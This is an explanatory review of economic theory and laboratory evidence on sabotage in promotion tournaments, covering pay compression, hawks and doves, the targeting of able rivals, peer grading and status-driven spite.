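Pay compression is not always necessary, though. It is in the example, because the first small act of sabotage costs almost nothing, so workers always commit some and the best spread is always below 100. But in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, Liu, Lu and colleagues analyse a two-person contest in which sabotage has a multiplicative effect instead of subtracting from output. They find that two equally productive contestants can still reach Lazear and Rosen's efficient outcome if sabotage is ineffective or costly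 enough.

The calculation also assumes that effort is useful to the employer. People who want a promotion may spend their time lobbying or flattering the boss instead. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that the firm may benefit if colleagues sabotage people who do this and so discourage it.

### Separating rivals and keeping out hawks

Lazear also proposed keeping the contestants apart, because employees at different sites find it harder to spoil each other's work. Before the break-up of the telephone company AT&T, its president usually came from one of the subsidiaries. Lazear attributed this to sabotage, which seemed to be more common when people at head office competed with each other. Running a subsidiary may also be better preparation for running the company.

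Moving workers apart can partly replace narrowing the pay gap. If separating the two workers doubles the cost of sabotage, from two to four times the cost of effort, the best pay spread rises from 33 to 60, and net output per worker rises from 0.8 to 2.25.

Penalties also make sabotage less attractive, although often the organiser can only take back the prize. Curry and Mongrain (2009) studied this penalty for cheating, which is mathematically similar to sabotage. They found that it deters more people if the prize then goes to another contestant. An honest contestant may win because a rival is disqualified, and would risk losing that chance by cheating.

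Another of Lazear's proposals concerns personality. He distinguished aggressive, uncooperative workers, whom he called hawks, from more cooperative doves, and suggested that firms take the difference into account when they put people together. The trouble is that hawks have no reason to identify themselves. With a spread of 100, and assuming that doves never sabotage, the example gives these payoffs above the loser's prize:

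| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk's payoff | 42.5 | 47.5 |
| Dove's payoff | 40 | 45 |

Everyone would rather compete against doves, so a firm that tried to hire only doves would attract hawks as well. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that assessment centres could help screen applicants, though far from perfectly.

Lazear and Rosen had found a similar problem when workers differ in ability. Weaker workers prefer to join firms that employ stronger workers, and prizes alone can't sort them efficiently, so employers rely on credentials and past performance. A good record is less useful for keeping out hawks, because sabotage may have contributed to it.

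In the example, a hawk beats a dove 55 percent of the time. If half of a firm's recruits are hawks and it promotes the winners of random pairings, hawks make up about 62 percent of those left after five rounds. Lazear expected hawks to dominate the upper ranks of organisations where promotion depends on winning. He therefore thought that bonuses based on absolute results might work better for senior managers than pay based on comparison.

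But hawks don't always have the advantage. Klunover (2020), in *Nice guys don't always finish last*, models a two-round elimination tournament with four players, only some of whom are willing to sabotage. Under certain conditions, the players who refuse to sabotage are more likely to win.

### Why rivals attack the ablest

In a contest for a single prize, the strongest rival is usually the best target for sabotage, even when weaker rivals also have a chance of winning. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, explains that a contestant has to beat everyone to win and already has a good chance of beating the weaker rivals.

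Suppose that, given her own luck, Ann has a 40% chance of beating Bob and an 80% chance of beating Carl. She wins if she beats both, so her chance of winning is 40% × 80% = 32%. If sabotage can add 5 percentage points to one of these chances, sabotaging Bob raises her chance of winning to 45% × 80% = 36%, while sabotaging Carl raises it only to 40% × 85% = 34%.

All the other contestants make the same calculation, so the strongest contestant loses the most output and the chances of winning become more equal. In one version of Münster's model they become exactly equal, however much the contestants' abilities differ. This happens if each unit of sabotage does the same damage, its cost depends only on the saboteur's total sabotage, and everyone sabotages everyone else at least a little. If one rival were still more likely to win than another, each saboteur would gain by shifting some sabotage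 towards that rival.

This can make the contest unattractive to able people. Suppose three workers compete for one prize, sized so that another unit of effort is worth 1 to each of them. For two ordinary workers, effort costs *e*²/20, so they each choose 10 units at a cost of 5. For the third, more able worker, effort costs only *e*²/24, so this worker chooses 12 units at a cost of 6. A unit of effort helps against both rivals, while a unit of sabotage hurts only one, so it is worth half as much. If total sabotage of *s* costs *s*²/10, as before, each worker commits 2.5 units in all.

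The ordinary workers direct most of their sabotage at the abler one, who loses about 3.8 units of output while they lose about 1.8 each. Each of the three ends up with an average output of about 8.2 and a one-third chance of winning. The abler worker has done more work for the same chance and is worse off by 1. If all three could earn the same elsewhere, the abler worker would be the first to leave. Münster shows that in some cases the most able workers stay out of the contest and the firm is certain to promote one of the least able.

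Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, also found that more able employees suffer more attacks and may not have the best chance of promotion. In his model, some people have a comparative advantage in sabotage, and the damage one attacker does depends on how much the others have already done. Münster notes that, as a result, the contestant with the highest expected output does not necessarily suffer the most sabotage.

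Some contestants are also easier to harm than others, perhaps because of their position in the firm. Münster shows that these "easy victims" attract more sabotage and win less often. He relates his results to psychological research on workplace bullying, where some studies describe the victims as unusually punctual, conscientious and eager to achieve, while others find them unassertive and poor at handling conflict. Münster suggests that colleagues attack the first group because they are dangerous rivals and the second because they are easy to hurt. Since his theory can explain either pattern, these findings are only a weak test of it.

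The choice of victim also depends on the design of the contest:

- **Several prizes.** Hsueh, in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, finds that offering more than one prize can redirect sabotage towards weaker contestants. This makes it more likely that high performers win. An employer worried about losing its best people might therefore divide the prize as well as narrow the spread.
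- **Several rounds.** Contestants may attack weak rivals early on to eliminate them. Those who expect rivals to attack the leader later may hold back at first, or even sabotage themselves, to avoid being in front. Once a lead is too large to overtake, sabotage no longer has a purpose.
- **Elimination contests.** Amegashie and Runkel (2005), in *Sabotaging Potential Rivals*, allow contestants to sabotage someone they might meet in the next round. In some cases only the ablest contestant does so. This contestant has the most to gain from an easy final, so interferes with the stronger player in the other semi-final.
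- **Teams.** When teams compete, it can be best to attack the other team's weakest member. If each member's work makes the others' more productive and extra effort brings diminishing returns, the team loses most from damage to its smallest contribution.
- **Two contestants.** There is no choice of victim, but one side may still attack more than the other. Liu and colleagues find that the more productive contestant doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks, and that sabotage can be greater when the two are closely matched.

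Employers can sometimes protect the leaders from sabotage by keeping interim results secret. This is difficult when a firm holds repeated promotion contests, because everyone can see who won the earlier ones.

### More rivals and outside candidates

Konrad studied interest groups that can either promote their own project or undermine a particular competitor's. He found a dispersion effect, in which harming one rival also helps all the others. Because only the saboteur spends resources on sabotage, each group would prefer that another group do it.

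Among *n* equally able contestants, an extra unit of effort improves a contestant's position against all *n* − 1 rivals, while an extra unit of sabotage improves it against only one and is therefore worth 1/(*n* − 1) as much. If the employer adjusts the prize so that everyone still chooses 10 units of effort, each contestant in the example commits 5/(*n* − 1) units of sabotage in total. That is 5 units with two contestants, 2.5 with three and 0.5 with eleven. Sabotage never reaches zero in the example, but in Konrad's model it stops once there are enough contestants.

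More contestants also weaken the case for narrower pay gaps. With two workers, the incentive to work should be a third as strong as it would be if sabotage were impossible. That fraction rises to two thirds with three workers and about 95 percent with eleven. A firm that can choose among many similar candidates can therefore keep large prizes without much risk of sabotage.

Konrad's result depends on the contestants being similar. If one person is far ahead of a large field, everyone else still has a strong reason to want that person to fail, even if each hopes somebody else will carry out the sabotage. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008) found no effect of group size in a laboratory experiment, but sabotage in their experiment reduced every opponent's output, so it did not test Konrad's argument.

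According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Chen showed in 2005 that a firm can also reduce sabotage by considering outsiders when its own candidates perform poorly. An employee can't easily sabotage someone who works elsewhere, but good work improves the employee's chances against every candidate. When only two employees compete for a job, harming the colleague improves an employee's chances as much as an equal amount of effort does. If the firm adds an equally strong outsider, harming the colleague helps only half as much as effort.

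The outsider also lowers the employees' chances of promotion, so the firm may need a larger prize to keep them working as hard. The larger prize doesn't undo the benefit, since it raises the value of effort and sabotage in the same proportion.

### Evidence from firms

Saboteurs usually hide their actions, and few firms record them. In 2015 Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies outside sport. Evidence from laboratory tournaments and football rule changes supports Lazear's claim that larger prizes increase sabotage, but there is much less evidence from ordinary workplaces.

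An early exception is Drago and Garvey's 1998 survey of employees in Australian manufacturing. They found that people helped their colleagues less when their pay depended on relative performance. Amegashie describes the same result as workers being less willing to help when they had more to gain from promotion.

Lazear's argument predicts this, but refusing to help is not quite the same as sabotage. Sabotage in his model takes effort, while refusing to help saves time. An ambitious employee may help less because of a heavier workload, without wanting anyone to fail. Survey data also make it hard to separate the effect of promotion prizes from other differences between workplaces. The findings are better evidence that competition reduces cooperation than that it leads people to destroy each other's work.

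Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, looked for signs that Japanese firms narrow pay gaps to prevent sabotage. They used a survey of 1,861 white-collar employees of large firms in five industries, and classified each person as a hawk or a dove based on six questions about topics such as cooperation and the prospect of promotion. Younger employees, men and the better paid tended to be more hawkish. The better paid may be more hawkish because hawks win promotions, or because success makes people more competitive.

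The researchers then compared the share of hawks in each industry with the variation in wages. Among employees aged 30 to 39, industries with more hawks had more equal pay, with a correlation of −0.51. They concluded that large firms compress the pay of younger staff to limit sabotage. But among employees aged 40 to 49 the pattern reversed, with a correlation of +0.71. Five industries are also too few to support a conclusion, and the survey measured attitudes and did not record any sabotage.

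Firms may compress pay for other reasons. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi mention Akerlof and Yellen's theory that workers consider it fair for pay to differ less than productivity. They also cite Frank's idea that people accept lower pay in return for being near the top of their firm's pay scale. Narrow pay gaps alone therefore can't show that an employer fears sabotage.

In Tachibanaki and Takeuchi's theoretical model, sabotage does more damage than Lazear's conclusion requires. They assume that hawks find sabotage easier than productive effort, so two hawks destroy more than they produce, and a hawk and a dove together produce nothing. The paper recommends a narrower pay gap, but if these results held literally, the best gap would be zero. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi attribute the negative output to their simple production function.

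In a comment on the ranking system that the drug company Merck introduced in 1986, Murphy repeated an anecdote from the computer columnist John Dvorak. A friend of Dvorak's had reportedly won a promotion after breaking into the office messaging system, reading everyone's memos, sabotaging shared software and changing colleagues' appointments. The anecdote illustrates how one person might sabotage many rivals at once, but it isn't evidence of how common such sabotage is.

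The account of Microsoft's ranking system also comes from journalism. Chowdhury and Gürtler took it from a 2013 article by Will Oremus, which they also cite for the claim that the system contributed to the company's decline. One engineer's remark can't establish how common sabotage was, and a company of that size may decline for many reasons. Withholding information from colleagues is plausible even where the prizes are modest, because it takes very little effort and is hard to prove.

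## Laboratory tournaments in which players can buy sabotage

People who sabotage colleagues at work hide it, but in a laboratory the experimenter sets the price of sabotage and records every unit that people buy. Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch used this method in a series of experiments in the 2000s. Participants chose one number to represent effort and another to represent sabotage, and paid a known cost for each, rather than doing actual work.

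### How the tournament worked

Harbring and Irlenbusch describe the most informative experiment of the series in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (2009), and published it in a journal in 2011. They put 336 students in Bonn and Erfurt into groups of four, with one member acting as the employer and the other three as workers. The employer first chose whether to pay the workers 300 or 600 "Talers" in total, and how to divide it. The workers could all get the same amount, or the winner could get 48, 96, 144 or 192 Talers more than each loser. The employer could also offer no contract, in which case nobody earned anything in that round.

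After seeing the contract, each worker chose effort of up to 100 and sabotage of up to 50. Effort of *e* cost *e*²/70 Talers and sabotage of *s* cost *s*²/20, so sabotage cost three and a half times as much as the same amount of effort. Each unit of sabotage reduced the output of each of the other two workers by one unit. The computer then added a random number between −60 and 60 to each worker's output, and the worker with the highest output won.

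Each worker's luck spreads evenly over a range of 120, so among evenly matched workers one more unit of effort adds 1/120 to the chance of winning. A unit of sabotage adds the same, because it also puts the saboteur one unit further ahead of both rivals. Workers who care only about money should therefore choose effort and sabotage so that:

*prize spread / 120 = e/35 = s/10*

With a spread of 96, each worker should choose 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage. Sabotage by each of the two rivals then removes 8 units of a worker's output, leaving 12 on average. The employer earned 3 Talers per unit of output and bore 30 percent of the wage bill, so in theory the best contract combined the widest spread with the lower total and earned the employer 126 Talers a round.

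The groups stayed together for 30 rounds. After each round everyone saw the three workers' outputs, but not how much sabotage anyone had chosen.

### Sabotage and the prize spread

In their earlier experiments, Harbring and Irlenbusch raised the winner's prize without holding total pay constant, so they could not tell whether the prize or the total pay changed people's behaviour. In this experiment, the employer could vary each separately. The table shows how much effort, sabotage and output per worker increased compared with rounds of equal pay.

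| Prize spread | Effort: predicted | Effort: observed | Sabotage: predicted | Sabotage: observed | Output: predicted | Output: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 14 | 7.1 | 4 | 4.4 | 6 | −1.5 |
| 96 | 28 | 13.4 | 8 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.8 |
| 144 | 42 | 17.6 | 12 | 6.4 | 18 | 4.9 |
| 192 | 56 | 20.9 | 16 | 8.2 | 24 | 4.7 |

Effort and sabotage both rose with the prize spread, as Lazear had argued, but mostly by less than the theory predicts. At the smallest spread, however, players engaged in as much sabotage as predicted but made only half the predicted effort. The smallest spread produced more than half as much extra sabotage as the widest.

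This complicates the advice to narrow pay gaps. Reducing the spread from 192 to 48 would cut the extra sabotage by about half and the extra effort by two thirds, leaving output no higher than under equal pay. If people start to sabotage as soon as there is anything to win, an employer may gain more by abolishing a small prize than by shrinking a large one. But the differences in output are too uncertain to confirm this. The employers also chose the contracts themselves, and may have chosen equal pay for some groups because they were already cooperating.

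In the main version of the experiment, workers on equal pay chose an average of 24.9 units of effort and 5.7 of sabotage, although the theory predicts that they would choose none of either. Effort fell by about 0.45 units a round and sabotage by about 0.08.

### Generous pay

Doubling the total wage while keeping the spread the same raised effort by about 9 units. In theory it should have had no effect, because every worker gets the extra money whatever happens. Other experiments had found that workers respond to generous pay by working harder, and here they did so even while competing with each other. The effect persisted in the last round, when working harder could no longer encourage further generosity.

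Sabotage did not fall when wages rose, though. Harbring and Irlenbusch explain that workers who reciprocate with extra effort also improve their own chance of winning, whereas those who reciprocate by giving up sabotage reduce it. The working paper's abstract nevertheless states that the response to higher wages "mitigates the sabotage problem". The abstract of the journal version of *Sabotage in Tournaments* mentions only the higher effort.

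The higher wage did not pay for itself either, since it cost the employer 90 Talers and increased output by about 7.9 units per worker, which was worth 71 Talers.

Some evidence suggests that stingy pay increases sabotage. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, Harbring and Irlenbusch's 2005 experiment found more sabotage when the organiser had chosen low prizes than when the rules of the experiment imposed them. They suggest that people feel less guilty about sabotage after being treated badly, and may use it to hurt the organiser, who loses the output. The later experiment included a similar comparison, in which some employers had to pay the lower total. Their workers behaved much like those whose employers had chosen it, so the 2005 result may depend on the details of the design.

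### Naming sabotage and talking about it

The main version used neutral language. Participants were players of "type I" or "type II", and the workers chose "number A" and "number B". A second version called the participants employer and employees, and the numbers "work" and "sabotage". A third kept the neutral language but let all four group members send each other messages that everyone could read.

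| Average per worker | Neutral wording | Sabotage named | Group chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 34.3 | 35.0 | 43.6 |
| Sabotage, all contracts | 9.5 | 7.1 | 4.4 |
| Sabotage under equal pay | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Sabotage in tournaments | 11.0 | 9.9 | 8.2 |
| Output | 15.4 | 20.8 | 34.7 |
| Share of rounds with equal pay | 28.7% | 28.5% | 60.0% |

Calling sabotage by its name reduced it by about a quarter overall, but most of the reduction came under equal pay, where there was no prize and sabotage fell by more than half. In tournaments it fell by only a tenth, which could easily be due to chance with only 12 groups in the named version. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that the effect may explain why corporate codes of conduct devote so much space to uncooperative behaviour, but their results give less reason to expect such a code to restrain people competing for a promotion. The wording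 also changed in several ways at once, so the word "sabotage" may not account for the whole effect.

Communication had a much larger effect. Groups that could talk often agreed that the employer would pay everyone the same high wage and the workers would work hard without sabotaging each other. Employers chose this contract in almost half of all rounds. At the higher wage, workers in the chat version produced about 39 units each. This earned the employer roughly 170 Talers a round, well above the 126 expected in theory from the best tournament. The workers were also better off.

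Equal pay accounts for only part of the drop in sabotage. Under the same contract, workers who could chat still chose about 3.5 fewer units of sabotage than workers who could not. But the gains from communication disappeared in the last round, when nobody could punish a broken promise by withdrawing cooperation later.

The workers would have done even better by all putting in little effort and taking turns winning, but they never discussed this. Harbring and Irlenbusch think this may be because the employer could read every message. Talking might therefore have helped the employer much less if the workers could have talked privately.

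### When employers choose a tournament

Employers set up a tournament in 59 percent of rounds in the neutral version, and in about 85 percent in a separate version where workers could not sabotage each other. In the version without sabotage, employers most often chose the widest spread with the lower total wage, which is the optimal choice in theory.

Falk, Fehr and Huffman obtained a similar result in 2008 with a cruder form of sabotage. Each of two workers could either leave the other's output alone or destroy all of it. Harbring and Irlenbusch report that employers offered smaller prizes when sabotage was possible, and that workers sabotaged each other less often when the prizes were small.

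This experiment is stronger evidence for Lazear's explanation of narrow pay gaps than the Japanese wage data, because the two groups of employers differed only in whether their workers could sabotage. It shows that employers can learn to take sabotage into account when setting pay, at least when they see the output of the same three workers 30 times.

### Group size

Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, varied the number of contestants and the share who won a prize. The number of contestants had almost no effect on effort or sabotage. People seemed to work hardest when winners' and losers' prizes were balanced.

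Harbring and Irlenbusch's model predicted that group size would make no difference. The result doesn't test Konrad's dispersion effect, because each act of sabotage reduced every rival's output instead of a single victim's.

Sabotage that lowers every rival's output does more damage in a larger group. Suppose the 2009 experiment had used five workers instead of three, with a spread of 96. The theory would still predict each worker to choose 28 units of effort and 8 of sabotage. But each worker would lose 8 units to each of four rivals instead of two, so average output would fall from 12 to −4.

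A newer experiment did find an effect of group size. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, used a Tullock contest, a standard model in which a contestant's chance of winning depends on their share of total performance. Participants could spend money to improve their own performance or reduce everyone else's. Each group had three or five potential contestants, each of whom entered with a probability of 25 or 75 percent. In one condition, participants made a separate choice for every possible number of entrants, while in the other they made a single choice without knowing the number.

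People sabotaged less when they faced more rivals, as Stäbler's model predicted, and they also put in less effort. The dispersion effect would not explain the drop in effort, and it cannot explain the drop in sabotage either, because here, too, sabotage hit all rivals at once. In a Tullock contest, each contestant has less to gain from any kind of spending when there are more rivals.

In groups of three, four and five, people also sabotaged more than the model predicted. Stäbler suggests that they may have enjoyed beating a larger field or may have been spiteful, and warns against relying on larger groups to prevent sabotage. Stäbler could find only one earlier experiment with a known number of rivals, the 2008 one. Konrad's argument, which concerns sabotage aimed at one person, therefore still seems to lack a direct laboratory test.

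Stäbler also found that groups performed better when contestants did not know how many others had entered, provided there was at least a 6 percent chance of being the only one. Lone contestants have no reason to make an effort if they know they are alone, but if they don't know, they work in case they have rivals, and nobody is there to sabotage them. Concealment did not reduce average sabotage, and in one of the four conditions it slightly increased it.

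### Retaliation

In the 2009 experiment, workers could not easily take revenge. A worker whose output was 20 units lower than expected could not tell whether a rival or bad luck had caused the shortfall. Any sabotage in return would also have hit the third worker, who might have been innocent.

In the experiment *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (2004; journal version 2007), Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues let participants choose whom to sabotage. The amount of sabotage depended on whether favourites or underdogs were in the majority. Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) studied contests between two people, in which victims always know who sabotaged them. Chowdhury and Gürtler report that in both experiments victims retaliated, and the fear of retaliation discouraged people from sabotaging first.

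Expected retaliation makes sabotage less worthwhile. In the two-worker example from the start, another unit of sabotage is worth 1 and each worker chooses 5 units. Suppose the two compete repeatedly, and each expects the other to return half of every unit in the next round. Another unit is then worth only about half as much, and the best amount falls to about 2.5 units. If each expects the other to return every unit in full, neither has a reason to start.

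The threat of retaliation can deter sabotage only if victims know who harmed them and will meet that person again, so Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that organisers make acts of sabotage public. But they describe an experiment by Bolle, Tan and Zizzo (2014) in which people could retaliate against retaliation. The threat of revenge could then set off a spiral of attacks that ended in the worst possible outcome for everyone. An organiser who exposes saboteurs may therefore need to punish them as well, so that the victims don't do it themselves.

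### Attacks on the leader

When a contest has several stages, rivals can see who is ahead and sabotage that person. Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013), in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage*, tested this in three-person contests. Whoever led going into the final round was sabotaged more than the others. Participants anticipated this and put in less effort early on.

A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. If each unit of lead is worth 1 to a worker and early effort of *e* costs *e*²/20, a worker who fears no sabotage chooses *e* = 10. If each of the two rivals adds 0.4 units of sabotage against the leader for every unit of lead, only 0.2 of each unit survives to the end, and the best early effort falls to 2. If the rivals wiped out the whole lead, the best early effort would be zero.

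Gürtler and colleagues propose keeping the interim standings secret, and in their experiment this increased early effort. Secrecy removes the reason to target the leader in particular, but contestants still have an incentive to sabotage their rivals.

Vandegrift and Yavas found that better players also suffered more sabotage in contests between two people. Münster's explanation, that contestants concentrate on their most dangerous rival, can't apply when there is only one rival. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a model by Deutscher and colleagues that could explain the result. In it, weaker contestants gain less from productive effort, so they put in less of it and turn to sabotage instead. If so, hiding the standings would not reduce sabotage much, because the weaker player is motivated by their own low ability and has only one possible target.

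### Small stakes and abstract choices

The students in the 2009 experiment earned an average of €19.40 for about two hours. The widest prize spread was worth 96 cents a round and the narrowest 24 cents. A worker who chose 16 units of sabotage, the most the theory predicts, paid about 6 cents.

The average of 5.7 units of sabotage under equal pay cost roughly a cent, so it could reflect boredom or curiosity as easily as spite. Random mistakes would also make the average positive, because nobody could choose less than zero. The increase with the prize spread is harder to dismiss, because careless choices would not vary with it.

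It is less clear whether people at work would sabotage more or less than these students. A promotion can be worth years of higher pay, which makes the temptation much greater. But a saboteur at work may lose their job and has to harm a colleague they know, whereas players in the 2009 experiment were anonymous and did not risk dismissal. The experiments therefore give better evidence about what makes sabotage rise or fall than about how common it is.

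The effect of naming sabotage suggests that neutral wording makes people more willing to do harm. Stäbler's experiment kept the wording neutral but made the damage real: a charity received money according to how well each group performed. Sabotaging rivals reduced the donation, yet participants in groups of three or more still sabotaged more than the model predicted.

In all of these designs, participants also saw sabotage and its price listed among a few options, and the experimenter had plainly allowed it. An employee, by contrast, first has to think of a way to harm a colleague and then decide whether it is acceptable.

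## Laboratory work in which colleagues grade or spoil each other's output

In many jobs, employees can hold a colleague back just by giving the boss a worse impression of the colleague's work. Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007), in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, recreated this in a laboratory. Participants did half an hour of real office work and then graded one another, rather than choosing numbers to represent effort and sabotage.

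### Grading a rival's envelopes

The 160 students worked in groups of eight, preparing letters to candidates for a job in the economics department. For each letter, they typed a name and address into a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside. Each letter took 60 to 90 seconds.

Afterwards, each student went round the room and counted the envelopes that each of the other seven had finished. They also opened one randomly chosen envelope from each person and graded its quality from 0 to 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same. The grades were anonymous. The researchers also hired a letter carrier from the US Postal Service to count and grade all the envelopes, to get a measure from someone with no stake in the result.

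Everyone earned $1 per envelope, multiplied by its quality. Two of the experiment's four versions paid only this piece rate, and the other two added a $25 bonus for the person with the highest quality-adjusted output. Within each pair, one version used only the supervisor's assessment, while the other averaged the assessments of the supervisor and the seven colleagues.

When there was a bonus and colleagues' grades counted, a student who cared only about money would have reported that everyone else had produced nothing. The researchers expected few people to be so brazen. They had the students address envelopes by hand so that quality would be partly a matter of opinion and a low grade would be easier to justify.

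| Average per person | Piece rate | Tournament, only supervisor's grades count | Tournament, colleagues' grades count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality by colleagues | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The first column combines the two piece-rate versions, which did not differ significantly. Peer grading therefore did no visible harm when there was no bonus. The bonus raised output by about one envelope per person when the supervisor did the grading, but output fell below the piece-rate level when colleagues' grades counted as well. The 2010 journal version of *Tournaments and Office Politics* also concludes that tournaments increase effort only when there are no office politics.

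In the last column, colleagues credited the average person with about two fewer good envelopes (a fifth of the total) than the letter carrier did. Fewer than half of their counts were correct, compared with almost 80 percent under the piece rate. The most profitable lie was to report zero, but colleagues did so in only 9 of about 280 reports.

Students systematically undercounted the output of only those colleagues who had produced more than they had. On average, they reported a lead of four envelopes as three. They were more willing to give low grades for quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, they took about 0.19 off the grades of even colleagues who had produced as much as they had.

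The bonus was expensive even without office politics. Each group produced about 9.4 more good envelopes, for which the employer paid $25 on top of the usual $1 each. To justify this, an envelope would have to be worth about $3.67 to the employer.

### Why unfair grades reduce effort

Almost 90 percent of all the students said they had expected colleagues to report their output correctly, but only 60 percent of those in the tournament where colleagues' grades counted said this. Students who expected correct reports produced about 4.7 more good envelopes than those who did not. When Carpenter and coauthors controlled for this expectation, the drop in output in that tournament disappeared.

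If graders took two envelopes off everyone's total, the ranking would stay the same and working harder would improve a person's chances as much as before. The incentive to work weakens when graders give less credit for additional work, or when their grades are arbitrary enough to act like luck. In the two-worker example from the start, each worker chooses 10 units of effort. If colleagues credit only half of each additional unit, each worker's best choice falls to 5. If their arbitrary grades also double the range of luck, it falls to 2.5.

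In the experiment, unfair grades also reduced the piece rate. Colleagues supplied seven of the eight assessments and gave credit for about 79 percent of true output, so if the supervisor was accurate, one more good envelope earned about 82 cents instead of a dollar. The bonus would still have made up the difference if that envelope had raised the chance of winning by 0.7 percentage points. Money alone therefore probably doesn't explain why people produced less than under a plain piece rate. They may have expected harsher grades than they got, or resented depending on colleagues who had a reason to lie.

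The evidence about expectations is weaker than the comparison between versions, because the students reported their expectations after grading each other. Those who had just marked others down may have assumed that others had done the same to them.

### Men, women and expected sabotage

Expecting sabotage may also lead people to commit more of it. Dato and Nieken (2014), in *Gender differences in competition and sabotage*, studied two-person tournaments in which participants encoded words as numbers and could pay to reduce their opponent's score. They chose how much to sabotage before starting work. Men and women performed equally well, but men chose about twice as much sabotage. Men won more often as a result, but they also paid more for sabotage and did not earn more overall.

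Chowdhury and Gürtler report that when men and women competed against each other, women suffered more sabotage. This would happen even if men never singled women out, because men sabotaged more than women did and each woman's opponent was a man. When participants learned their opponent's gender beforehand, men worked harder, especially against women, and still sabotaged more than women did.

Dato and Nieken (2018) ran a follow-up experiment with 384 students to find the reason, reported in *Gender Differences in Sabotage*. Participants typically scored about 100 points in five minutes and could then take up to 70 points off their opponent. The winner received the equivalent of €15 and the loser €6. Doubling the amount of sabotage quadrupled its cost. The table shows the results for groups that included both men and women.

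| Average points | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent's score unknown: sabotage chosen | 23.4 | 12.6 |
| Opponent's score unknown: sabotage expected | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Opponent's score known: sabotage chosen | 30.2 | 14.4 |
| Opponent's score known: sabotage expected | 28.4 | 19.4 |

Men chose more sabotage than women and also expected more. Expectations matter in this contest because the computer adds nothing random to the scores and a contestant needs just enough sabotage to finish ahead. But in the two-worker example, the best amount of sabotage is the same whatever the rival does.

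Dato and Nieken then tried to give men and women the same expectations about their opponent's sabotage. In one version, participants saw how much sabotage earlier participants in a position like their opponent's had chosen. In another, they stated how they would respond to each amount of sabotage the opponent might choose. The difference between men and women was no longer significant in either version. If men cared more about winning or less about the other person, they should still have chosen more sabotage than women in response to the same amount of sabotage.

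However, only about 48 people were in the mixed groups in each version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Participants may also have exaggerated the sabotage they expected to excuse their own. When they knew the opponent's score, differences in expectations accounted for only about a quarter of the gap.

Many participants also gave up money by not sabotaging. When the opponent's score was unknown, women chose no sabotage in 32 percent of all their decisions even though some sabotage would have been profitable, given what they expected the opponent to do. For men the figure was 18 percent. Fear of risk and reluctance to do harm could each explain part of this.

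### Sabotage without a prize

Other people do harm even when it earns them nothing. In the envelope tournament where only the supervisor's grades counted, students still credited colleagues with about one good envelope too few. Carpenter and colleagues suggest this was an emotional, perhaps unconscious, response to competition. They estimate that such feelings account for 47 percent of the under-reporting when colleagues' grades did count, and strategy for the rest.

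This division is rough, partly because the under-reporting when grades did not count was only marginally significant. Colleagues gave each other slightly too much credit under the piece rate, and using that as the baseline raises the emotional share to 59 percent. Some students may also have wrongly thought that the grades they gave affected the bonus.

In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) removed the prize. They paid 585 students in Rennes and Lyon a fixed wage of €1 for each of ten periods. In each period the students had up to two minutes to decode numbers into letters, a deliberately tedious task. They could stop at any time and read a magazine without losing pay. The computer put them into new groups of three each period.

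In the basic version, participants saw only their own score. In a second version, they also saw the scores of the other two people in their group, and so their own rank. In a third, they could then pay 5 cents for each point they took off another person's score, up to 20 points per person. The victim's pay did not change, and they did not learn who was responsible. A fourth version let people buy points for themselves at the same price. Some groups also saw a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst. At the start of each period, everyone who saw their rank could also see how often their new co-workers had previously come first and last.

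People averaged 23.2 correct answers without rank information and 28.8 with it, although nobody earned anything by working harder. When sabotage was possible, the average was 25.5 before any sabotage and 25.1 afterwards. As with the envelopes, most of the loss came from people doing less work, which lowered the average by 3.3, while sabotage itself removed only about 0.4.

Participants in the sabotage version did no work about 8 percent of the time, compared with less than 1 percent when they saw ranks but could not change them. Charness and colleagues suggest that some people refused to work in such an unethical environment. The figure was 6 percent when people could only add to their own scores, so fear of sabotage can't be the whole explanation. Some may have lost interest in a ranking in which others could buy a higher place.

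| | Ranks shown plainly | Ranks shown with medals and donkey hats |
|---|---|---|
| Share who paid for sabotage in a given period | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Share who did so at least once in ten periods | 34.7% | 51.4% |
| Average points bought by those who sabotaged | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Cost as a share of the period's wage | 20% | 26% |

Uncertainty about the scores did not discourage saboteurs. In another version of the experiment, participants saw each co-worker's score only to within two points. Half of them still paid for sabotage at least once.

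### Status, envy and spite

The behavior Charness and colleagues observed cost participants money and could not earn them any, so it is not quite sabotage if sabotage has to bring a material gain. But the equation for the best amount of sabotage still applies if rank itself is the prize.

Participants mostly sabotaged the person immediately above them or someone with the same score, which suggests that rank mattered. Someone who simply enjoyed doing damage, or who was pressing buttons out of boredom, would have had no reason to be so selective. Revenge also played a part, because people sabotaged more after being sabotaged, even though they now faced different co-workers and could not have known whom to blame.

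The experiment had no version in which people could sabotage without seeing ranks, so it can't show how much of the sabotage the ranking caused and how much would have happened anyway once people had the option. The medals and donkey hats are the closest thing to a test. They changed neither the pay nor the price of sabotage, yet the share of people who sabotaged in a given period doubled. Since these symbols only made rank more conspicuous, this is the study's best evidence that concern for status can produce sabotage when no money is at stake.

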